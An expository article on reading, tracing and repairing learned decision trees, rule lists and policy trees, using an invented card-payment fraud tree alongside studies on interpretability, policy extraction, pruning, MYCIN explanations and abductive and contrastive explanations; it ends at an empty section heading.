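# Inspecting and repairing learned rules and decision trees that keep changing

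## Learned rules and trees, and the people who maintain them

A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a decision. Trees, along with lists and sets of if-then rules, are among the oldest products of machine learning. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) traces deriving such rules from data back to the 1970s. Banks use rules to stop suspicious payments, hospitals use them to warn doctors about drugs, and researchers have trained trees to play video games and steer simulated robots. Rules and trees are attractive because a person can read them, which nobody can do with the millions of numerical weights in a neural network.

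Maintainers have to read learned rules and trees more than once. New kinds of cases arise while a system is in use, and people find faults that someone has to correct. Automatic components may also be revising the same rules, so a person who understood them in March can be wrong about them in April.

### A tree that holds card payments

An invented bank holds some card payments for human review. Its decision tree uses three tests, called conditions: whether the amount is over 500 euros, whether the merchant is new, and whether the card is abroad. The tree tests the amount first. Above 500 euros, it holds the payment if the merchant is new. If the merchant is not new, it holds the payment only if the card is abroad. At 500 euros or less, it passes the payment if the card is at home. If the card is abroad, it holds the payment only if the merchant is new. The points where the tree tests a condition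 are its internal nodes, and the end points, which carry the decisions, are its leaves. This tree has five internal nodes and six leaves.

| Leaf | Amount over 500 euros? | Merchant new? | Card abroad? | Decision | Conditions that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | not tested | hold | 2 or 3 |
| 2 | yes | no | yes | hold | 2 |
| 3 | yes | no | no | pass | 1 |
| 4 | no | not tested | no | pass | 0 or 1 |
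| 5 | no | yes | yes | hold | 2 |
| 6 | no | no | yes | pass | 1 |

Three yes/no conditions allow eight combinations. Leaves 1 and 4 cover two combinations each and the other leaves cover one each, so every possible payment ends at exactly one leaf. At least two conditions are true at every "hold" leaf and at most one is true at every "pass" leaf, so the tree holds a payment exactly when at least two of the three conditions are true. This rule is much shorter than the tree, but finding it by following branches takes some work, partly because some paths contain a test that does not affect the decision.

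The two standard algorithms for learning decision trees, CART and C4.5, build them from past cases with recorded outcomes. The algorithm searches for the single test that best separates the outcomes, splits the cases on it, and repeats the search within each group (Grari, Arni and colleagues, 2025, in *ACT*). CART scores a split by Gini impurity, which for two outcomes equals 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of one of them. Impurity ranges from zero, when all cases in a group have the same outcome, to one half, when the outcomes are evenly mixed.

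Suppose 100 of 1,000 past payments were fraudulent, which gives an impurity of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A split at 500 euros puts 200 payments on one side, 70 of them fraudulent, and 800 on the other, 30 of them fraudulent. The impurities of the two sides are 0.455 and about 0.072, and their average weighted by size is 0.2 × 0.455 + 0.8 × 0.072, or about 0.149. If no other test gives a lower figure, this one goes at the top of the tree. Splitting stops when a group is pure or reaches a limit on size or depth, and each leaf takes the majority outcome of its cases.

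The search is greedy, meaning it takes the best next split and never reconsiders an earlier one. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015) argue in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis* that this makes trees less accurate and harder to read in practice. Searching all possible trees for the best one is not feasible, which is one reason people have tried other forms.

### Rule lists and rule sets

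A rule joins one or more conditions with "and" and attaches an outcome. An ordered rule list is a chain of such rules, written as if, else if, else, and the first rule that fits a case determines its outcome. Letham and colleagues give an example learned from Titanic passenger records. The list gives adult males a 21% chance of survival. For anyone else, it gives third-class passengers 44%, first-class passengers 96%, and everybody left over 88%. The order matters because the 44% applies only to the women and children in third class, not to third class as a whole, since the first rule already covers the men.

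To learn a list, Letham and colleagues first mine the data for combinations of conditions that occur often enough to be worth a rule. Their algorithm then explores possible lists by moving, adding or removing a rule, and favours lists that fit the data and have few, short rules. They used this method to build a stroke predictor from the records of 12,586 patients with 4,148 recorded factors.

An unordered rule set drops the chain. Every rule whose conditions hold "fires", and a default rule covers the cases where none does. The payment tree makes a tidy rule set:

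- hold if the amount is over 500 euros and the merchant is new;
- hold if the amount is over 500 euros and the card is abroad;
- hold if the merchant is new and the card is abroad;
- by default, pass.

A payment that meets all three conditions fires all three rules, which does no harm because they agree. But if somebody adds a rule that passes every payment by anyone who has been a customer for ten years, some payments will fire one rule for "hold" and one for "pass". Siala and colleagues call this negative overlap, and the system needs a tie-break. An ordered list settles such conflicts by position. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) warns that lists may be harder to interpret than plain rules, and the Titanic example shows why. A tree avoids these conflicts because each path from the top to a leaf is one rule, and exactly one rule fires for any case.

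FOIL, one of the rule learners that *On The Stability of Interpretable Models* (2018) examines, adds conditions to a rule until the rule covers few cases of the wrong class. It then sets aside the cases the rule covers and starts on the next rule.

### Trees that choose actions

An agent, such as a game-playing program or a robot controller, acts repeatedly, and each action changes the situation it faces next. Its policy is the mapping from situations to actions. A policy tree is a decision tree with actions at its leaves. Learning one is harder than learning a classifier because there is no record of the right action for each situation. *SPOT* (2025) notes that finding the best such tree is in general NP-hard, which means no known method can find it in reasonable time for every large problem.

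Most researchers therefore train a neural network first and then train a tree to copy it. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduces VIPER, an algorithm that does this in rounds. In the first round the network plays, and VIPER records each situation with the network's action. In later rounds the newest tree plays. It reaches situations that the network would have avoided, and VIPER records what the network would have done there. After each round, CART learns a new tree from everything collected so far, with extra weight on situations where a wrong move would do more harm. VIPER keeps the best tree from all the rounds. The resulting trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and performed perfectly on Atari Pong, a simplified Pong, and the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

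Bastani and colleagues report that their method gives trees about ten times smaller than plain imitation does. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, could not confirm the advantage on the original Pong game, where weighted and unweighted trees of the same size did about equally well. One of several possible reasons they suggest is that their own trees test differences between two quantities, such as the distance from player to ball, as well as single quantities. Their method turns the finished tree into a Python program of if-else statements that a person can edit. With 64 nodes, these programs matched or beat the neural network on six of eight Atari games. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) also starts with a tree copied from a network, then prunes it in steps so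 that a person can follow how it became smaller.

### Where the answers to the conditions come from

The payment tree depends on information from outside the payment. The amount comes with the payment, but whether the merchant is new depends on a merchant database and on somebody's definition of "new". Policy trees also depend on outside sources. The Atari programs of Kohler and colleagues test the coordinates of objects on the screen, which a separate tool extracts from the game's memory. On a real robot, sensors and a vision model would have to supply the coordinates.

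Sometimes a condition depends on a learned model. *ARMS* (Aparício, Barata and colleagues, 2020) describes payment systems in which a classifier scores each transaction's probability of fraud and rules then use that score, for instance to accept anything below 0.5. In the tree of Grari and colleagues, a language model answers every condition. Each node holds a yes/no question in plain language, such as whether a patient's own description mentions a certain symptom. Learning starts from a neutral question. A language model compares the cases that the question sorted rightly and wrongly and proposes a better wording, and the algorithm keeps the wording with the lowest impurity. In *GPTree* (2024), a language model answers some questions directly, while generated code or a clustering step answers others. The code nodes always return the same answer for the same input, but their accuracy depends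 on the code that the model wrote.

Such trees can work on free text, while earlier ones worked only on tables. Part of the decision is also hidden, because an auditor can read the question and the answer but not how the model got from one to the other.

### Operators, tuning and repair

An operator is a person responsible for tuning or repairing a deployed system, whether or not they built it. In payments this is often a fraud analyst. In hospitals it may be a clinician. The four members of alert-governance groups interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* were two pharmacists and two nurses. In *Explanatory Debugging*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) argue more strongly for repair by someone other than the builder, because when a program learns from one person's data, as a spam filter does, the specialist who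 wrote the learning algorithm cannot fix each resulting program, and only the user can judge whether its rules are right.

Tuning means moving a threshold or a weight to get a better balance from a structure that works as intended. If the bank's reviewers cannot keep up, an operator may raise the threshold from 500 euros to 600 and accept that some more fraud will get through. Repair means correcting a fault. If the merchant database marks every shop as new after a change of name, the tree holds a 700-euro payment for a wedding cake from a bakery that has traded for decades under another name, and no threshold will fix this without causing errors elsewhere. Tuning and repair can look alike on the screen, because a wrongly set threshold or weight is also a fault. In *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) draw a similar distinction between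 editing, where experts inspect and improve a model's internals, and debugging, where they fix a model that misbehaves, but they concede that the two overlap.

Both jobs depend on the operator's mental model, the picture of the system that a person uses to predict its behaviour. Teso and colleagues distinguish a structural mental model, which covers how the system works inside, from a functional one, which is often enough for using the system. For the payment tree, "big payments to new shops get held" is an adequate functional model, but it would not help anyone find the renamed bakery.

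Mental models can change quickly. Kulesza and colleagues asked nine students with no experience of machine learning to correct errors in category labels, supposedly assigned by a computer, on transcripts from an unrelated study. At first, nearly all of the students thought that the computer relied on single keywords. After about 20 minutes with written explanations, seven mentioned relationships between neighbouring passages and five mentioned combinations of words. Five also mentioned probabilities, though the students still tended to expect fixed rules. The study was tiny and a researcher had assigned the labels, so it is evidence that explanations can change people's beliefs, but not that those beliefs became accurate.

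### What revises the structure

An updater is any automatic component that changes the structure or the components that evaluate the structure's conditions. Each change it makes is called a revision. There are several kinds of updater, and their revisions look very different.

An online learner adjusts the structure as new cases arrive. The prototype by Kulesza and colleagues treated every label a user corrected as new training data and immediately updated its other predictions, so one correction could cause changes the user had not asked for. Scheduled retraining reruns the learning algorithm on fresh data, every night or every quarter, and replaces the old structure with the result. The bank's next tree might test the merchant first and still decide every payment as before, because "at least two of three" does not depend on the order of the tests.

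An automated editor works on an existing structure. ARMS switches payment rules off and changes their priorities to find a smaller set that performs as well. Aparício and colleagues, who work for the fraud-detection vendor Feedzai, report that it kept the original performance with about half of one client's rules and about a fifth of another's. The second client's analysts would have had to learn which four fifths of their rules were now off. In *RL-LLM-DT* (2024), a language model writes the tree as Python code and revises it in successive versions. The third and fourth versions were semantically identical, so a new version does not always behave differently. Other editors change only one number, such as the learned alert threshold in *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020).

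Changes to an upstream component are the hardest to notice because the rules themselves stay the same. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, describe a hospital alert for smokers who were taking no medicine to help them quit. The alert relied on a list of such medicines by ingredient, including varenicline. In 2021 the US drug regulator approved varenicline as a nasal spray for dry eyes. When the spray entered the drug database, it was automatically added to the list, and the alert stopped firing for smokers who used the spray but took no other medicine on the list. One of the researchers found the fault after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray and wondering about the list.

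People wrote that hospital rule by hand, but a learned tree with the same condition would have failed in the same way. AHRQ PSNet's *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a US government summary of a survey of hospital informatics officers, reports that most respondents' health systems had at least one malfunction of this general type within a year, and that the weaknesses behind such malfunctions often go undetected.

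An operator who comes back to the payment tree after a month away therefore has three questions. The first is what the tree now contains, which the six leaves show if the operator can read them. The second is why it held this customer's payment, which depends on the path the payment took and on whatever supplied the answers along it. The third is what has changed since the operator last looked, which the tree on the screen cannot show, even if every line is the same as before.

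## When a person can read a learned structure

A structure is legible to the extent that a person can read it and predict from it what the system will do. Researchers use "legible", "interpretable" and "comprehensible" loosely, and may mean any of three properties: small size, conditions that test things whose meaning the reader knows, or simulation, where the reader can work out the system's output for a new case by hand. The payment tree has all three properties, but a structure can easily have one without the others.

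Suppose a tree tests whether "component 17" is over 0.3 and then whether "component 4" is over 1.2, where both are numbers from an earlier statistical step. A clerk could apply this tree without error and have no idea whether its decisions were sensible. By contrast, a fraud analyst with 400 plainly worded payment rules understands each rule, but she has to search all 400 to work out what the system will do with a given payment.

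Simulation is the easiest of these properties to test. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) adopts a definition that requires a person to be able to step through every calculation behind a prediction in reasonable time. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) adds "what if" questions, which ask the person to work out the output after a small change to the input, and treats both tasks as a minimum. If people fail them, nobody should call the model interpretable, even for single cases. Passing them is weaker evidence that the model is interpretable, as the example of the clerk shows.

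### What the usual measures count

A person cannot judge the readability of every tree while a learning algorithm runs, so designers have the algorithm use a count instead. For trees, this is usually the number of leaves or the depth, which is the number of tests on the longest path. The payment tree has a depth of three.

Leaf counts can make a simple rule look complicated. "Hold if at least two of three conditions are true" takes six leaves. "Hold if at least three of five are true" takes at least 20, whatever the order of the tests, though it is no harder to remember. Repetition also inflates the count. Suppose the bank wants to hold large payments to new merchants and any payment made abroad at night. A tree that tests the amount and the merchant first must repeat the tests for "abroad" and "at night" in two places, which brings it to seven leaves. A reader who notices that the two subtrees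 are identical only has to learn them once, but a reader who misses this may later change one copy and forget the other.

A tree's depth measures only its longest path. Wu and colleagues prefer average path length, the number of tests that an average case goes through, because counting nodes penalises a tree that settles most cases quickly and uses complicated logic only for a few outliers. If 750 of 1,000 payments leave the payment tree after two tests and the other 250 after three, the average is 2.25. The average depends on which cases are included, and it can make a tree look easier to read than an operator will find it, because the payments that customers complain about may well be the unusual ones at the ends of the long branches.

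Rule sets are usually measured by the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. An ordered list can have few rules and few conditions and still be hard to follow. Like the third-class rule in the Titanic list, each rule after the first applies only when none of the rules above it do, so a reader must check nine other rules to know when a one-condition rule in tenth place applies.

Overlap is the share of cases that fire more than one rule. A designer could remove the harmless overlap between the bank's three "hold" rules by replacing them with the tree's three "hold" paths, written as rules. The new rules never fire together, which improves the overlap score, but they are worse than the originals because they contain eight conditions instead of six, and two of the eight are negated.

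### Experiments with readers

Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, asked 69 students, computing specialists and data-mining experts about small trees, and 52 of them completed all 98 questions. The trees sorted animals into classes such as mammal or reptile, using properties such as whether they gave milk or had feathers. Respondents put an animal in the right class 97.6% of the time. Accuracy fell to 87.7% when they had to work out which properties would have to change for the animal to land in a different class, and to 72.8% when they had to find an unusual property within a class, such as a bird's inability to fly. On that last task, experts scored 89% and students 64%. Respondents could easily follow one path through a tree, but found it harder to answer the kind of question an operator would ask when looking for a fault.

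Respondents also rated how hard the trees were to comprehend. The average rating correlated at 0.97 with the number of leaves but at only 0.57 with depth. However, the ratings covered just 11 trees with 3 to 10 leaves, and the survey's authors warn against extending the result to large trees. On the question-answering tasks, the strongest influence was the depth of the deepest leaf a person needed for the answer, so a big tree can be easy to use if the answer lies near the top.

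In side-by-side comparisons on a scale from −3 to 3, respondents preferred trees with four leaves to trees with ten by 1.92 points, and meaningful names to meaningless ones by 1.54. They preferred a drawn tree to a plain-text one by 2.31, though the survey had already accustomed them to the drawn style. Checking a negated statement against a tree took longer and produced more errors than checking a positive one, and negation had a larger effect than extra depth or extra leaves. If the same holds for rule lists, the unstated negations in the lower rules make them much harder to read.

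In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues measured how much each kind of complexity slows people down when they use a rule set. They wrote rule sets by hand that recommended meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They recruited 900 online workers and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not step away during the task. Each extra line in a rule set added about one second to the time taken to answer correctly, and each extra concept added about six. A concept is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules, such as "merchant new and card abroad", which the bank might call "risky purchase". Repeating a single condition in several lines made no statistically significant difference.

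More surprisingly, people answered 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out such a combination each time than when it was named and defined separately. Names may still be useful to an operator who reads the same rules every week, because each question in the study concerned a different alien and participants had no chance to learn a name and reuse it. Lage and colleagues also cite earlier work in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made simulation faster. None of these changes affected accuracy much, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. The type of question mattered more. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer and made more mistakes when asked whether a changed observation would alter the verdict on a recommendation than when asked for a recommendation.

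Studies disagree about which form people read best. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule based predictive models*, tested business students who had never used any of the three forms. The students classified cases, checked statements against a model, and judged whether two models were equivalent. According to Piltaver and colleagues' summary, they did best with decision tables in which exactly one row fits any case, like the six-row table of the payment tree. Lage and colleagues mention a 1992 experiment in which users preferred trees to tables for games, and a 2016 one in which people described a model's behaviour faster and more accurately from unordered rule sets than from ordered lists. These experiments differ in experience, subject and task, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

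It is also hard to know how far to trust people's own ratings. Piltaver and colleagues used them as the standard for judging measures of tree size, and in the alien experiments difficulty ratings mostly rose and fell with response times. But *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which gathered more than 2,100 test responses, found that ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped people foresee the effect of a changed input. Its explanations were post hoc, meaning that a separate method computed them from a model that people did not read directly, so the finding does not overturn the 0.97. It is still a good reason to have operators predict a few cases rather than only asking them whether a new tree looks clear.

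### Noticing that the model is wrong

A person can simulate a model well and still fail to notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most with help from a linear model. The model added up a contribution from each feature, in this case $350,000 for every bathroom and $1,000 for every square foot. Some participants saw these figures and others saw only the predicted price. In the first three experiments, some had a model with two features and others had one with eight. The predictions were the same for all but one apartment, so for the rest only the presentation differed.

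People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. Those who saw the workings of the eight-feature model did worse than people who saw no workings. The model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high, and participants who could see the workings corrected this price less than participants who could not. This difference also appeared in a second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, but not in a third, where people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model. In the fourth, it appeared among people who got no warning but not among those who read a message that the apartment was unusual. The researchers attribute the difference to the displayed figures distracting people from the apartment itself.

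Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues say that trees, rule lists and expert users might give different results. A tree could make unusual cases easier to notice, because a reader follows a path of two or three tests instead of seeing every figure, as with a linear model, and so has less to distract them. But it could also make them harder to notice, because readers may focus on the conditions in the path when the case is unusual in some way the tree never tests. Both remedies, flagging unusual cases and having people judge first, would be easy to try with a tree.

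The participants' task also differed from an operator's, because they corrected single predictions, while an operator looks for the fault behind wrong ones. The study does give some encouraging evidence that reading a model helps to find faults. The researchers designed the three-bathroom apartment after seeing from the model's figures that it would overvalue extra bathrooms. They say such a case would have been harder to find with a black box.

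### Making a learned policy small enough to read

Policy trees copied from neural networks start out large, because the copying algorithm does not limit them to a size people can read. INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues' method for turning game-playing networks into Python programs, sets a limit on the number of leaves before learning starts. A tree with K leaves and yes/no tests has 2K − 1 nodes, so a limit of 32 leaves gives at most 63 nodes.

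A tree this small needs tests that can compare two quantities. In Pong, a sensible player moves up when the ball is above the paddle. A tree that can test only one coordinate at a time has to approximate this rule with many splits, such as paddle below 50 and ball above 50, then paddle below 60 and ball above 60. One test on the difference between the two coordinates replaces them all. However, this creates many candidate tests, since p quantities form p(p − 1)/2 pairs. The submarine game Seaquest has 172 quantities and therefore 14,706 pairs, and the algorithm ran out of memory. INTERPRETER first discards quantities that never change, which leaves 54 in Seaquest and 1,431 pairs. It then learns ten trees in rounds, as VIPER does, merges redundant branches in the best one and writes it out as a program. This takes a few minutes on an ordinary laptop processor.

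Anyone who knows Pong can find a fault in the resulting program by reading it. One of its six tests uses the opponent's vertical position, which should not affect where to meet the ball. The program's score did not reveal the fault, because the opponent's position and the ball's were 99.9% correlated during training. Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine-learning practitioners to assess Pong policies from four methods, and they rated INTERPRETER's highest for interpretability and trust. These results are only specialists' ratings, and Kohler and colleagues call for tests with other kinds of user.

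Their farming example is less convincing as a case of legibility. INTERPRETER copied a human expert's fertiliser schedule for maize, which applies 27, 35 and 54 units on days 39, 45 and 80 after planting. The program reproduces the schedule exactly with five tests, and an agronomist confirmed that the quantities it relies on make sense. But the tests include "nitrogen minus days since planting is below −17.5" and "nitrogen minus biomass is below −930.64". Unlike the difference between two screen coordinates, which is a distance, nitrogen minus days is not a quantity any farmer has a use for. The program is short, faithful and made of familiar words, but a reader would struggle to recover the three dates and amounts from it, and the expert's own schedule is far easier to understand.

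Another approach is to let the tree grow large and then cut it back under supervision. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves. Their main algorithm runs the policy, counts how often it visits each node, and selects a batch of the least visited nodes to remove. It then runs the pruned policy and measures the reward, which is the policy's score on its task. If the reward is high enough, the algorithm keeps the edit and records it. If not, it splits the batch in half and tries each half, until it has isolated the nodes that the policy needs to keep the reward high enough. It also merges neighbouring leaves that lead to the same action, which doesn't change the policy's behaviour.

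"High enough" has an exact meaning. Let R₀ be the original tree's average reward and R the reward of the latest accepted tree. The next tree must earn at least

min( max(R − Δ, Φ), R₀ − Δ )

where Δ is the loss allowed in one step and Φ is a floor that no accepted tree may fall below. Take R₀ = 200, Δ = 10 and Φ = 160. If the latest tree earned 185, the next must earn 175. If the latest tree had a lucky run and earned 210, the next needs only 190, because the last term stops luck from raising the bar. Small losses can add up from step to step until the floor stops them.

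Ringer and Tokic call this a non-inferiority test, but in medical statistics such a test requires researchers to show that a loss larger than the agreed margin is unlikely, given the random variation in their data. The pruning rule only compares one measured average with a threshold and makes no allowance for chance. Because the rewards vary widely, some edits may pass or fail by luck. On a task of landing a simulated spacecraft, the full tree earned 236.5 ± 95.5, and the reward fell to 137.9 at 116 leaves before rising to 206.4 at 32.

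The record of accepted edits is still useful. An operator can see which branch each step removed and how the policy scored afterwards, and can choose the 32-leaf tree over the larger one that scored worse. But the record cannot show how useful a branch would be in situations that never arose in the test runs. Rarely visited nodes are the first candidates for removal, and in a payment system a rarely visited branch might catch a rare and expensive fraud. Ringer and Tokic did not test their trees on readers either. They count leaves, and even 32 leaves is about three times the size of the largest trees in the survey by Piltaver and colleagues.

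### Whether legibility costs accuracy

Ringer and Tokic compared neural policies with the unpruned trees copied from them. The results partly support and partly contradict the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate. The figures are average rewards, and higher is better.

| Task | Neural policy | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole (CartPole) | 500 | 488 |
| Swimming robot (Swimmer) | 355 | 355 |
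| Landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) | 149 | 233 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walking robot (Walker2d) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The running and walking robots are the best evidence that using a readable structure can reduce performance. Even with as many as 1,024 leaves, far more than anyone could read, the trees scored about half as much as the networks. INTERPRETER's much smaller programs also failed on the walking robot and on a hopping one, and they could not match the network at the video game Tennis. Outside control tasks, Wu and colleagues found that ordinary decision trees were noticeably less accurate than neural networks on speech recognition and on medical predictions for sepsis and HIV. They trained their networks to favour behaviour a small tree could imitate, which makes the networks easier to understand, but the system still runs the network, and the tree only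 approximates it.

The results at the top of the table support the case for trees. The swimming robot shows that a tree can handle at least some robot control. The spacecraft result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Ringer and Tokic suspect that this particular network was badly fitted, and on a version of the task with finer controls the network scored 262 to the tree's 236. On that version, the full-size tree kept 90% of the network's reward, and pruning it to 32 leaves reduced that to 78%. INTERPRETER's programs outscored their networks on Pong, Asterix and Space Invaders with as few as 16 nodes.

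Some recent trees are built without copying a neural network. In *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise a policy tree for Overcooked-AI, a cooking game in which two players must cooperate. They report that the tree's average reward was 35.4% higher than the average for the methods they compared it with, which included six learned black-box policies and two agents that consult a language model while playing. Some of those methods were weak, and the tree's lead over the best of them in each setting was usually between 4% and 10%. The tree came first in eight of the ten settings with computer partners.

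The cooking tree also had an advantage over a tree for a walking robot, because people already have words for both its conditions and its actions. It chooses actions such as picking up an onion, and a separate program, not shown in the tree, works out the steps and turns needed to get there. A walking robot needs a stream of finely adjusted joint movements, and nobody has supplied a short vocabulary for those. This difference may explain much of the disagreement over accuracy, though no experiment here isolates it. If it does, how much accuracy a readable structure loses depends heavily on whether somebody has already found good conditions for it to test and good actions for it to choose, and on how well the separate program carries out those actions.

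## Tracing how one decision was reached

An operator who can read a whole tree may still need to find out how it handled one case. Suppose a customer on holiday complains that the bank held her 300-euro payment to a shop abroad. The operator looks up the trace, which records the conditions the system evaluated, the answer to each, and the branch or rule it took. The trace shows that the amount was not over 500 euros, the card was abroad, and the merchant was new, so the payment ended at leaf 5 of the payment tree, where the decision is "hold".

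### WHY and HOW in MYCIN

Tracing of this kind goes back to MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised doctors on infectious diseases. Its rules came from medical experts, not from data, and it asked the doctor for facts as it needed them. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues describe how the doctor could type WHY in response to any question and then ask HOW.

In a sample consultation, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program prints the rule it is working on. It has already settled three of the rule's conditions, which concern how the organism takes up a stain, its shape, and whether it needs oxygen. If the infection did not come from the hospital, the rule gives strong evidence, 0.8 on MYCIN's scale of certainty, that the organism belongs to the family enterobacteriaceae. When the doctor types WHY again,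 the program moves up a level and prints the rule that uses the family to identify the organism. HOW goes in the other direction, from a fact to its source. The source of the oxygen fact is another rule, while for the stain the program prints "You said so" and the number of the question the doctor answered.

To give these answers, MYCIN kept a "history tree" of the consultation. Each node stood for a goal, such as identifying the organism, and stored how the program had pursued it, by asking the doctor or by trying rules. It also stored whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why. The program could therefore explain why it had not reached a conclusion. For example, when a doctor asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, it cited the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus. That rule required a round organism, and MYCIN had already recorded that this one was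 rod-shaped.

A payment system needs something like HOW because other components determine whether some of its conditions are true. The tree mistakenly held a 700-euro payment to the renamed bakery for a wedding cake. An entry reading "merchant new: yes" correctly records what the tree received, but "merchant new: yes, from the merchant database" would also show the operator where to look for the error.

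*The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* describes how a trace could show a doctor that one of MYCIN's rules had fired without showing why anyone should believe the rule. The rules condense an understanding of disease, and only that understanding can justify them. A learned rule may have no such understanding behind it, only the past cases that it fitted.

### Traces of trees, lists and sets

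A tree has the simplest trace, because each case follows exactly one path. The operator only has to be careful about conditions that are missing from the trace. For example, a 300-euro payment made at home reaches leaf 4 after two tests, neither of which checks the merchant, so the trace doesn't show whether the merchant is new.

Rule lists need a longer record. The bank could write its policy as this list:

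- if the amount is 500 euros or less and the card is at home, pass;
- else if the merchant is new, hold;
- else if the amount is over 500 euros and the card is abroad, hold;
- else pass.

The second rule holds the holiday payment, and its only condition is that the merchant is new. As in the Titanic list, that condition doesn't fully explain the decision, because the rule fired only after the first one failed, and the first one failed because the card was abroad. A useful trace of a list therefore includes every rule above the one that fired, with every condition that made it fail. If the customer had spent 700 euros, the first rule would have failed on both the amount and the location, but a program that stops checking at the first false condition would record only the amount.

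Even a full trace of a decision list can miss a reason for the decision. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give an example that simplifies to these rules: if A and B, hold; else if C, pass; else hold. Suppose A and B are true and C is false. The first rule fires, and A and B together guarantee the hold. But C being false also guarantees it, because only the second rule can pass a payment, and that rule requires C. The trace does not mention C because the system stopped at the first rule.

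For a rule set, the trace also has to record conflicts. If the bank has added the rule that passes every payment by a ten-year customer, and the holiday customer qualifies, her payment triggers both that rule and the one that holds payments to new merchants abroad. The trace has to list both rules and the tie-break between them, such as a priority for each rule, because the fault might lie in either rule or in their order.

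MYCIN combined the evidence from its rules. In one consultation, the doctor had suggested *E. coli* with a certainty of 0.3, and three rules then raised the running total to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. The trace listed all four contributions. Because no single rule made the decision, an operator who wanted to change it would have had to consider all four.

### When a path contains more than the reason

The trace of the holiday payment is complete and correct, but it can still mislead the operator because it includes a test on the amount that did not affect the decision. The tree holds a payment when at least two of its three conditions are true. "Card abroad" and "merchant new" already make two, so the tree would have held this payment whatever the amount. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, call the presence of such unneeded tests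 path explanation redundancy, and argue that a path is therefore not yet a good explanation.

Suppose the operator sees the amount at the top of the trace and raises the threshold from 500 euros to 600. The next 300-euro payment to a new merchant abroad takes the same path, and the tree holds it again. Lowering the threshold to 200 would not release the payment either, because it would then go to leaf 1, which is also a "hold" leaf. Raising the threshold also changes decisions that nobody complained about. For example, the tree now releases a 550-euro payment made at home to a new merchant, which it used to hold.

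To say exactly which conditions matter, number the facts about a case from 1 to m. Let v = (v₁, …, vₘ) be the facts of the case in question, and let κ(x) be the decision that the structure gives for any case x. The decision to explain is c = κ(v). A set X of facts is sufficient for this decision if

for every case x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = c.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set that would no longer be sufficient if any member were removed. It explains why a decision was reached. The holiday payment has only one, which consists of "card abroad" and "merchant new".

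A contrastive explanation answers "why not another decision?" It is a set Y of facts whose change could alter the decision while everything else stays the same:

for some case x: xᵢ = vᵢ for all i not in Y, and κ(x) ≠ c.

Again, no member can be dropped. The holiday payment has two contrastive explanations, "card abroad" alone and "merchant new" alone, because changing either fact would release the payment.

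Every abductive explanation shares at least one fact with every contrastive explanation of the same case. If they shared none, changing the facts in the contrastive explanation could alter the decision while leaving every fact in the abductive one unchanged, even though those unchanged facts are supposed to guarantee the decision.

Contrastive explanations depend on the whole case, including facts that the path never tested. For example, a 700-euro payment to a new merchant ends at leaf 1 after two tests. Judging by the path alone, correcting the merchant's status seems enough to release it. That would release the wedding cake payment if the customer paid at home. If the card was abroad, the correction would only send the payment to leaf 2, where the tree also holds it. All three conditions are then true, so two of them have to change. An operator who relies only on the path could correct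 the database and wrongly tell the customer that the problem is solved.

Four of the payment tree's six paths contain a redundant condition:

| Leaf | Conditions on the path | Decision | Redundant condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 500 euros, new merchant | hold | none |
| 2 | over 500 euros, known merchant, abroad | hold | known merchant |
| 3 | over 500 euros, known merchant, at home | pass | over 500 euros |
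| 4 | 500 euros or less, at home | pass | none |
| 5 | 500 euros or less, abroad, new merchant | hold | 500 euros or less |
| 6 | 500 euros or less, abroad, known merchant | pass | abroad |

Testing the conditions in a different order would not reduce the redundancy. All three are interchangeable in the rule, so a tree that starts with the merchant or the location also has four redundant paths out of six.

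### How much redundancy trees contain

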